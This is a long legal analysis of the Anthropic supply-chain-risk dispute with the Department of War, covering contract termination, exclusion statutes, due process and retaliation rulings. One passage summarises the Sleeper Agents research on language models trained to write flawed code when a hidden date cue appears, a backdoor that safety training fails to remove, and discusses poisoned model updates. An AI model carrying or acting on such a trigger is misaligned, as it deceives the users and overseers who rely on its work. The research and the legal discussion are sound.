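A supplier can also stop doing business with the government by declining to bid or letting a contract expire. But if the government holds an option and exercises it properly, the supplier has to perform on the agreed terms. One common clause lets an agency extend a service contract by up to six months at existing rates, which gives it time to find a replacement. In their February posts, Trump and Hegseth also gave six months for the phase-out, but neither cited a contract clause as the reason Anthropic had to keep working.

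The standard clauses give the supplier no matching right to terminate for convenience. It may stop work if the government commits a serious breach, such as failing to pay for a long time, but if a court later decides that the breach was not serious enough, the supplier is in default.

The duty to keep working during a dispute makes this harder. The standard clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those that another clause can resolve, such as a disagreement about the price of a change. A claim that the government broke the contract may not be covered. An agency can use a stronger version, which also covers breach claims, for work it considers essential. Suppose a supplier discovers that the Department has used its model for mass surveillance in breach of their contract. Under the standard clause, the supplier has an argument for stopping work at once, but under the stronger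 version it would probably have to continue and seek money later.

A military supplier may find it harder to leave than its contract suggests. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. The Post reported that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Much of that use was through Maven Smart System, a military platform run by the software company Palantir, so Anthropic's right to withdraw also depended on its contract with Palantir.

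Amodei offered to help the Department change suppliers, and his offers affected the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The court took this to mean applying public pressure rather than exploiting the Department's dependence on Claude, partly because a company gives up much of its leverage when it offers an orderly handover. Anthropic likewise wrote in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that if the two sides could not agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

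### What the injunction left open

The Department could therefore have dropped Claude without any security finding. It could have stopped adding money to the July 2025 agreement and let it expire, or ended it early on the agreed terms. Where Claude was part of another company's product, the Department could have negotiated a contract change with that company to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor, probably paying something for the switch.

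The March injunction left all of these routes open. In August, Judge Lin reasoned that a permanent injunction would not harm national security, partly because the government could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

But an agency cannot make an unlawful order lawful by carrying it out through routine purchasing decisions. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies argued in the same case that removing Claude was only "internal IT housekeeping". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument because the agencies had acted within days of the President's order and said they were following it. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on this claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Any of these agencies may still replace Claude because a rival model is cheaper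 or works better. The Department may do the same, but it has less need to while the § 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of its systems.

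## Excluding a supplier as a security risk

When an agency bars a supplier from future work, the supplier loses the chance to compete for contracts, which courts treat as a separate harm from losing an existing one. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal body that trades in farm products, had barred a company from its business for five years over alleged misuse of inspection certificates. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company had no right to a contract, but held that officials could not declare it ineligible without a fair procedure for contesting the charges and the evidence.

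Money is also a poorer remedy for a ban than for a cancelled contract. A court can work out what a supplier spent on cancelled work, but it can't easily estimate what the supplier lost on contracts it never bid for, or from private customers who left after reading an official finding against it.

### Suspension and debarment

The government ordinarily bars a company through debarment, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The official in charge has to decide whether the company is presently responsible, meaning honest and competent enough to trust with public money now. A conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, theft or tax evasion can justify debarment. So can a serious breach of a government contract, such as a wilful failure to perform, if the evidence shows it probably happened. The official can also debar a company for any other cause serious enough to affect its responsibility.

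The official must send the company a notice that proposes debarment and gives the reasons. The company has 30 days to respond. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or judgment, it can call witnesses and question the government's. The company cannot win new contracts while the official decides, so even this procedure does it some harm before it has been heard. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years, and the official can end it early if, for example, the company replaces the managers responsible.

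Suspension is a temporary ban that an official can impose with only adequate evidence of wrongdoing and an immediate need to protect the government. The company can respond after the ban takes effect. The ban ends after 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department requests an extension, unless legal proceedings have begun.

Both bans apply across the executive branch, though agencies may let existing contracts continue. The regulation allows agencies to impose the bans only to protect the government, not to punish the supplier.

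A refusal to sign new contract terms fits none of the listed grounds. The Department would have had to rely on the catch-all ground, and Anthropic had kept its existing promises and could dispute the facts. Instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the February orders left Anthropic "permanently debarred" from federal contracting without any of these steps.

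### Two statutes that replace the usual procedure

Congress has given agencies a faster way to exclude suppliers that might compromise government technology. It passed what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that a global technology industry left the Department's systems open to attack. The statute omits the usual debarment procedure. Judge Lin presumed this was because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights.

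The 2018 act that created 41 U.S.C. § 4713 gave a similar power to every executive agency. Congress passed it the year after the government ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls § 4713 "rarely used".

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Department | Any executive agency |
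| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Technology covered | National security systems, and information technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
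| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, before the decision |
| Urgency exception | None, since there is no notice to delay | The agency may delay notice, but must give it as soon as practicable |
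| Report to Congress | Before exclusion, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | The same discussion, though urgency can delay the report |
| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days |

Section 4713 covers more suppliers and more technology than § 3252, but it also gives suppliers more procedural protections. Neither statute sets an end date for an exclusion, although § 4713 requires the agency to review its decisions every year. A company that wins in court can have the exclusion set aside but does not receive damages for the business it lost in the meantime.

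### Michael's memorandum as a risk assessment

Both designations rest largely on Michael's memorandum of 2 March. He described a risk that grew in stages, from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. The risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when, by his account, the company asked for a role in approving operations. It rose further when Anthropic became hostile "through the press", and finally when one of its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

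Most of this concerns Anthropic's behaviour rather than its software. On the technical side, Michael warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the Department would be running a black box "controlled by a hostile party". He did not explain how Anthropic could access a model already in use, or why the Department's own testing would miss a problem in a new model.

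A better technical argument than the one he made is that the Department might not catch a fault that a supplier planted deliberately. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, showed that a developer can train a model to behave well until it sees a particular cue. Some of the models in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A customer who does not know the cue might run thousands of tests and never see the fault.

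But the same is true of every company that sells the Department a model. To single out Anthropic, the Department needed a reason to think Anthropic was more likely to do it, and Lin found that the only remaining reason was a lack of trust based on the company's questions and public statements.

### Judge Lin: a law against covert sabotage

Michael argued that Anthropic's terms met the definition in § 3252 because they gave the company an "operational veto". Lin rejected this. In her view, Congress aimed the statute at "covert acts or hacks", not at suppliers that openly state their terms. She also did not think that a technology supplier becomes a potential adversary of the United States by asking hard questions or refusing to move in a negotiation.

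The Department's own past reading of the law supported her view. Its 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Senate committee had likewise written about counterfeit parts and malicious code.

However, the word "covert" does not appear in the definition, and the statute concerns what an adversary *may* do, so the Department did not have to wait for an actual attack. Its lawyers made this argument in court. They said that Anthropic's hostile statements and its question about the military operation suggested that it might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way, and that judges should give such predictions the greatest deference. Lin accepted the principle of deference but saw no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage from a company that had negotiated politely for months and offered to help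 the Department replace it.

The Department also failed to follow the required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record did not mention any that officials had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees didn't either, although the law required them to discuss the measures considered. One obvious alternative was to remove Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions.

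The government answered that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that Michael never raised this problem in his memorandum, and that debarment rules already restrict subcontracts. Her second point is weaker. Debarment applies to the whole executive branch, so it is hardly less intrusive than a ban from national security systems, and the subcontracting rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. The Department had better options, such as refusing new versions of Claude or negotiating Anthropic's removal from particular contracts.

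Another problem was that the wrong official assessed the risk. Department regulations assign that job to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved AI risk assessments to his office. Lin answered that the regulation had not changed and that Michael had not said the proper official was unavailable. The rule is useful in a case like this because a negotiator who has just failed to get his terms is poorly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous.

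Finally, Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's background report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the designation. The report contained no evidence of the claimed risks. The government then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and relied on the danger of a poisoned update. Courts normally let an agency head start with a preference, but Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

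The judge cancelled the designation instead of sending it back to the Department for a better explanation. Courts sometimes leave a decision in force while an agency corrects its procedure, but she thought this decision was also wrong in substance, and the government had not shown that cancelling it would do any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit majority: control is enough

Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, began with different words in § 4713. Under that section, the threat can come from "any person", and it is enough that this person might "manipulate" how a product works and so "deny" its use to the customer. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, quotes the definitions he used. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or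 allow", so neither requires secrecy or bad intent.

On this reading, Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as writing that he had no reason to doubt them, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had affected government users. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but this was not decisive because the Department would eventually need newer versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

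The wording partly supports Katsas. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the earlier statute and "any person" in the later one. In § 4713 it also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests it could have required malice throughout if it had wanted to. A tool that will not work is also equally useless to a commander, whether its maker is a spy or has moral objections.

But the dictionary meaning is broad, because every software developer skilfully arranges what a product will and won't do. A model that refuses to design a nerve agent would meet the definition, and so would a program that locks out users without a licence. Officials would still have to find that excluding such a product was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work, so the limits on exclusion have to come mostly from those two findings.

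The majority did not apply them strictly. It held that judges owe "more deference" to the Department on national security assessments, and that once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Such a review would be a real administrative problem, since Claude was part of many other companies' products. But the same reasoning would justify fully excluding any widely used product, and those are the exclusions that do the most harm.

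The training argument also doesn't fully fit the disputed restrictions. At the May hearing, Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build its ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this was not currently possible because Claude would have to know whether a human was involved in the decision, according to Courthouse News. If that is right, Claude could not have enforced the weapons restriction. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that Anthropic clearly had the technical ability to interfere with the military's use of its model. Future training could give Anthropic some such ability, but that is a prediction about a later product.

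### Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" (quoted by CCIA). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports the opposite in its case summary, writing that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition.

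Her reasoning follows the common interpretive rule that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. "Extract data" fits her reading less well, because a company can collect data openly, but theft is a natural reading of the phrase in a law about threats to supply chains.

Henderson also objected to the power the majority's reading would give officials. Under that reading, she wrote, a contractor that can enforce its contractual limits would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product whenever the Department thinks those limits unreasonable. Bot Mutiny quotes the choice Anthropic's replacement would then face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Henderson did not believe that Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

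A few invented cases show where the three readings part.

| What the supplier does | Lin on § 3252 | Majority on § 4713 | Henderson on § 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service hides an off switch in a radio | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| A US company secretly trains a model to fail during certain strikes | Probably a risk | Risk | Risk |
| A US company openly trains a model to refuse certain strikes | No risk | Risk | No risk |
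| A US company has the customer promise not to order certain strikes, and has no control over the model | No risk | Unclear | No risk |

The last case is unclear because Katsas relied on Anthropic's control over each new version of Claude. A company that handed over a finished model, with the means to retrain it, would have a better argument that it could no longer manipulate the model.

### Due process and the "stigma-plus" test

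The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process. Damage to reputation alone does not normally trigger that protection, so under the "stigma-plus" test a company must show that the government both harmed its reputation and took away something to which it had a legal right. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a state law let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the label and the ban together required notice and a hearing.

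In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided on 18 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit considered whether that protection extends to the chance to compete for government work. The Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which hurt its reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts and financial assistance. According to Lin, the court held that losing the right to be considered for contracts on equal terms is a typical "plus".

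Unless the Department can show a specific need for urgency, it therefore has to notify a company before applying such a label, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. The court sent the case back to the Department but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

Lin applied *Hesai* to Anthropic nine days later. The government had labelled Anthropic an adversary in the designation, and its orders had cost the company the right to compete. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but its sources dated from after her injunction suspended the orders. She also found no reason for the government to have acted without warning. The Department controlled when any new version of Claude went into use, so a short delay would not have been dangerous, as it can be when, for example, a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government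 freezes it. With advance notice, Anthropic could also have explained that it had no access to models already running on the Department's systems.

The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim in September because it found that the Department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The Department sent a supplementary notice with its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth declined to reverse the decision. The majority accepted that the need to act quickly justified excluding the company before hearing from it.

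Anthropic separately argued that Hegseth had misused the urgency exception in § 4713. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that in April the same three judges called the meaning of urgency one of the case's "novel and difficult questions". In September the majority held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic had already made its case to Hegseth and lost, so an earlier opportunity would not have helped.

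This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, where the court would not presume that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference. The majority did have concrete evidence, since Hegseth had considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it. But an official who has publicly called a decision final, as Hegseth did on 27 February, may be less willing to reverse it than one who has not yet decided.

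The evidence of urgency was also mixed. The country was at war, and officials could reasonably want to stop contractors from building Claude into more systems. Yet the Department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on the day Anthropic received its notice. A 30-day reply period would have fitted within the phase-out. If officials were worried about new installations, they could have frozen those temporarily while they waited for the reply.

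### How far the courts disagree

The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, which explains much of the disagreement over who counts as one. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. So even the judges who ruled against Anthropic did not defend the designation Lin cancelled.

The cases also covered different actions. Lin reviewed the President's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation together, and the government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion, a narrower measure with a formal procedure. By September it also had a fuller exchange between Anthropic and the Department to consider. A judge could, without contradiction, find the February measures excessive as a whole and the exclusion lawful.

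The judges would still have disagreed on other points if both courts had applied the same statute. Both laws require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin required evidence that officials had considered some, while Katsas accepted a general explanation of why partial measures would be slow and costly. Lin found no urgency and would not excuse the missing notice, whereas Katsas found enough urgency for the constitutional claim and treated any statutory mistake as harmless. Lin and Katsas also disagreed about whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's speech or to its contract terms, which Henderson did not decide.

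Most of these differences come from how much each court deferred to the government. The D.C. Circuit had already shown its approach in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin also accepted that security judgments deserve deference, but first asked whether the officials had made one. Her approach is more persuasive on this record, because Michael's memorandum gives so little reasoning to defer to. Katsas is more convincing when he says that a military customer need not plan its operations around a product it doubts. That is a strong reason to stop buying Claude, but § 4713 also requires a finding that nothing less than exclusion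 would be enough.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling. The company has argued since March that Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop "hostile nation states and other bad actors", not an American supplier with no ties to a foreign adversary. Frazier (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, writing that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

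A dictionary can show that "manipulate" may mean "operate skilfully" or "control by unfair or deceptive means", but only the surrounding text and the statute's purpose can show which sense Congress intended. The government's best reply is that Congress changed "an adversary" to "any person", and that courts should not restore a limit Congress left out. Under the federal appeal rules, the government may respond to a rehearing petition only if the court asks it to, and the court does not ordinarily grant a petition without asking for a response.

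If the full court ruled against the Department, the consequences would depend on its grounds. If it adopted Henderson's reading, the exclusion would have no legal basis, and the Department could not fix that by giving better reasons. If the court objected only to the late notice, it could do what it did in *Hesai* and leave the exclusion in force while the Department repeated the procedure.

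## When ending a contract punishes speech

An American public body can end most contracts without a good reason, but it may not end one to punish the contractor's speech. The First Amendment imposes this limit, and a company can rely on it even if it had no right to the contract. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a public college in Texas had declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract after he criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that his claim did not depend on having a right to another year. It reasoned that if officials could withhold benefits from their critics, they could suppress speech that they have no power to ban.

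Lower courts disagreed about whether this rule also protected independent businesses. The Supreme Court settled the question in two cases it decided on the same day in June 1996.

### The trash hauler and the towing company

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for six cities in Wabaunsee County, Kansas, under a contract the county could end at will. At commission meetings and in local newspapers, he accused the county commission of breaking the law, according to *Bd. of County Comm'rs v. Umbehr*, a summary by the free speech organisation FIRE. The commissioners tried to end his contract in 1990 and succeeded a year later by two votes to one. Waste360's *Contractor Wins Free Speech Debate Courts* reports that he then negotiated new contracts with five of the six cities. He sued the two commissioners who had voted against him.

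In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the trial court assumed that the commissioners had dropped a contractor for his criticism. It dismissed his case anyway, because it thought a county could take a contractor's comments into account. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, but that judges must weigh this protection against the government's interests as a customer. The Court did not decide why the commissioners had ended the contract.

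The other case, *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, involved an Illinois city that called towing companies in turn from a list. John Gratzianna, who owned O'Hare, said the city removed his company because he had refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and had supported the mayor's opponent, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*. The lower courts had held that only public employees could bring such a claim. The Supreme Court reversed because that rule would let a city avoid the constitution by relabelling a job as a contract, and so would "invite manipulation by government", according to the official summary on FindLaw. A city may not demand political support from a contractor unless it has a justification beyond disliking the contractor's politics.

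Amodei suspected such a motive, writing in a leaked memo to staff that the Department disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported President Trump. Judge Lin based her decision on Anthropic's public statements about AI, not on that suspicion.

Umbehr and Gratzianna were both already doing business with the government. In *Umbehr* the Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. That question did not affect Anthropic, because it had been supplying the Department for some time. In *Riley's American Heritage Farms v. Elsasser* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin's court, also applied the rule to a school district that stopped sending pupils on field trips to a farm after the farm's owner posted controversial tweets. The court let the farm seek an injunction.

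A supplier to the federal government has fewer remedies than Umbehr had. He sued under a civil rights statute that allows damages claims against state and local officials. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue them for damages over First Amendment retaliation. Anthropic could ask a court to cancel the measures and bar officials from enforcing them, but it could not make Hegseth pay for lost business.

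### The steps of a retaliation claim

A contractor who has criticised the government may also have performed badly, so courts need a way to tell punishment from an ordinary business decision. They usually use the test from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio, had told a radio station about a staff dress code and made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board cited both when it declined to renew his contract. The Court did not think that calling a radio station should give a teacher more job security, so it allowed the board to win by proving that it would have dropped him anyway.

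Under the version of the retaliation test that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied in August, the company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

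The government argued that the case involved only a negotiating position, not speech. Lin rejected this, relying partly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public employees' union as speaking on matters of great public concern when it bargained over pay and benefits. In her view, the First Amendment protected both Amodei's public statements and the reasons Anthropic gave officials in private. The D.C. Circuit majority ruled for the government but also accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI.

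The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about dealing with it, and 38 people who work on AI told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Anthropic kept criticising the government, but this did not hurt its case, because the standard is whether the measures would deter an ordinary person.

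Both courts therefore reached the same point, and the case turned on what had motivated the officials.

### Lin's evidence of motive

Lin found much of her evidence in the officials' own words. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by people with no idea of the real world. Hegseth also announced the designation before officials had begun the formal process of justifying it. Lin thought the timing made little sense unless he wanted to make a public example of the company.

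Insults on social media would be fairly weak evidence by themselves, because an official can dislike a company's politics and still drop it for a business reason. Michael's memorandum of 2 March is more damaging because it contains the Department's formal reasoning. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and treated this as a reason to distrust the company. He also listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" separately from its refusal of the contract terms.

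Lin also relied on timing. The Department had recorded no concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute reached the press, and Amodei's public refusal was followed by the measures the next day, 27 February. But that was also Hegseth's deadline, so the government would probably have acted then even if Amodei had refused in a private letter.

The government and Lin drew opposite conclusions from the email of 4 March in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here". The government argued that it would have stopped negotiating if Anthropic's public statements had been the problem. Lin thought officials were quietly working towards a deal while punishing the company in public, which suggested to her that they objected more to the publicity than to the company's negotiating position.

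Another explanation is that officials were using the designation to get better terms. That would be a poor reason for a security finding and is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, but it would not be retaliation for speech. The email therefore weakens the government's claim that Anthropic was dangerous more than it weakens the claim that the dispute was about the contract.

The government's remaining defence was that it "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused the clause silently. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, the Department had worked under the restrictions for two years without treating Anthropic as a risk. Second, the government's fear of secret changes to future models applied "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so in Lin's view Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing.

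The second reason relies on what the government's lawyers later said, but it is a doubtful account of what happened in February. Hegseth had offered Anthropic a way out if it accepted "all lawful uses" by the deadline. The lawyers' statement helps explain why the government lost, because it undercut their own argument that the contract terms had caused all of the government's actions.

### The majority's account: a dispute over terms

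In September the D.C. Circuit majority considered much the same events and found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Judge Katsas, whom Reason quotes at length, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Department knew this when it gave Anthropic the July 2025 award, and it kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. It acted only after Anthropic had refused the clause for the last time.

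Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He also pointed out that Hegseth's post was largely about business. Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct "a textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for access to the company's models for every lawful purpose. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

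Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February strongly supports this account, because his threats depended on whether Anthropic accepted the clause. There is no sign that he asked Amodei to stop giving interviews.

The timeline can't show whether Anthropic's refusal or its criticism prompted the Department's action, because both were new by late February and happened together. Anthropic had refused a demand that the Department began making only in the autumn, and it was publicly criticising the Department itself, not just warning about AI in general. The history before February is therefore weaker evidence than either court thought. Lin reasoned that the restrictions were too old to explain a sudden punishment, and Katsas reasoned the same about Anthropic's advocacy.

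The courts also described causation differently. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required it to prove that speech was a substantial motivating factor, and then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. The difference matters if officials had mixed motives. Suppose the refusal was enough to make Hegseth drop Anthropic, but the press coverage made him angry enough to designate it as well. Under Lin's test, the government loses on the designation unless it can prove that it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had said nothing publicly.

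A mixed motive seems likely on this record. Katsas is right that the exclusion probably would not have happened without the refusal, but his finding of no connection at all is hard to reconcile with what Michael wrote in the Department's risk assessment.

Another objection to Lin's conclusion is that she reached it by summary judgment, a decision without a trial that is proper only when no reasonable person could find the important facts differently. Judges usually leave disputed motives for trial, and two appeal judges later drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. However, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the July hearing, reports that both sides had told Lin the case was ready for a final decision on the written record. The government is therefore poorly placed to raise this objection.

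Judge Henderson concluded in her dissent that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the speech claim. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and agrees with her about the statute, it may never have to resolve the conflict over motive.

### Pickering, and when a buyer gets more leeway

A government can sometimes act against its employees and contractors for speech that it could not lawfully punish in a member of the public. The rule comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Marvin Pickering, a teacher in Illinois, wrote to a local newspaper criticising how his school board raised and spent money, and the board dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled for him after weighing his interest in commenting on public affairs against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. *Umbehr* extended this balancing test to contractors.

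The *Pickering* balance gives the government another defence. Under the ordinary test, the government loses if speech motivated its action and it can't show that it would have done the same anyway. Under *Pickering*, it can admit that speech was the reason and still win if the speech did enough harm to its work. Suppose a city hires an advertising agency to promote a vaccination campaign, and the agency's director then tells newspapers that nobody should get the vaccine. If the city ended the contract because of those statements, it would probably win.

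Lin held that the government could not use this defence because it had acted as a sovereign and not as a customer. The ban across all federal agencies and the third-party ban went beyond ending or declining a contract. She also saw the officials' effort to make an example of the company as a sign of sovereign power, since a public example is meant to deter others.

At the July hearing, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, accepted that *Pickering* would not cover measures unrelated to any government contract. But he called "sovereign" an imprecise word, because everything a government does is in some sense sovereign. He preferred to ask whether the government was regulating. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, suggested looking at the procurement rules to see what a government customer ordinarily does. He also doubted that *Pickering* applied at all, arguing that supplying an advanced AI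 model is nothing like an employee's job.

Mongan's comparison with procurement rules is more useful than either label. An agency acts as a customer when it ends a contract under the termination clause, but not when it bans a company across the government without the usual debarment procedure. Lin's point about public examples is weaker on its own. Any agency that announces why it dropped a supplier may deter others, and an ordinary termination should not lose the protection of *Pickering* because the agency made its reasons public.

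Lin then assumed that *Pickering* did apply, and still ruled for Anthropic. She held that the limits on the government's use of advanced AI are a matter of public concern, even when the debate begins with a contract. The government therefore had to show that its interest in national security outweighed Anthropic's right to speak.

Harlow's best argument was that the Department needs AI suppliers it can trust to be honest about what they have built. The Department can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed its specifications, he said, but it can't inspect an AI model in the same way, and the supplier could add an undisclosed restriction with each new version. Lin asked whether drones posed the same problem, since they could contain a hidden component that makes them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque than other software.

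He also argued that the Department could treat Anthropic's statements as evidence of what the company might do. That is sometimes correct. If a chief executive announced that his company would quietly disable any model used in an air strike, no court would make the Department ignore that statement. But Amodei had publicly accepted the Department's authority over military decisions, and as Mongan told the judge, a saboteur would have signed whatever the Department asked for and kept quiet.

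Lin concluded that the measures were far broader than any risk of sabotage could justify. They applied to agencies with no national security role and to private business unrelated to the military. She also thought the government had not acted as if it feared Anthropic. It had considered forcing the company to supply Claude, nearly agreed to a new contract the day after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos. She ruled for Anthropic on the speech claim against every defendant except a few uninvolved agencies, such as the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts.

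Lin's alternative ruling leaves a narrower case unresolved. If Hegseth had merely ended the Department's own agreement because he found Amodei's interviews disloyal, *Pickering* would apply, and a court would have to decide how much trust a military customer needs. The answer should depend on whether the interviews did real harm, for example by revealing classified work. Lin asked Harlow about an easier case, in which the government ended the contracts of everyone who had ever criticised the President, on the ground that critics might be anti-American. He would not commit himself, saying that *Pickering* would apply and that the result would depend on the facts the government could present. In her written opinion, Lin treated the point as settled, since criticism of the government is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects.

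### A national security case that the government won

The government's most useful precedent in the Ninth Circuit is *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). In March 2025 Trump signed an order ending collective bargaining at many federal agencies, saying that their work concerned national security. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House attacked federal unions for opposing his agenda. The unions argued that the order was retaliation, and they lost. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Ninth Circuit found that the order had a "legitimate grounding in national security concerns" and that Trump would have issued it even if he had not been hostile to the unions.

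Lin distinguished the case because the hostile remarks about the unions were outside the order, while those about Anthropic were in the challenged measures. This distinction fits the two posts of 27 February well, since each contains both insults and orders. It fits the formal designation of 3 March less well, because Hegseth signed that document separately. His post relates to it roughly as the fact sheet related to the order on unions.

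Michael's memorandum makes the comparison harder for the government. The unions had to rely on a document written for the press, but Anthropic could point to the Department's own risk assessment, which was hostile to the company's public statements. The government's security reasons were also weaker, since it had abandoned its main one by August.

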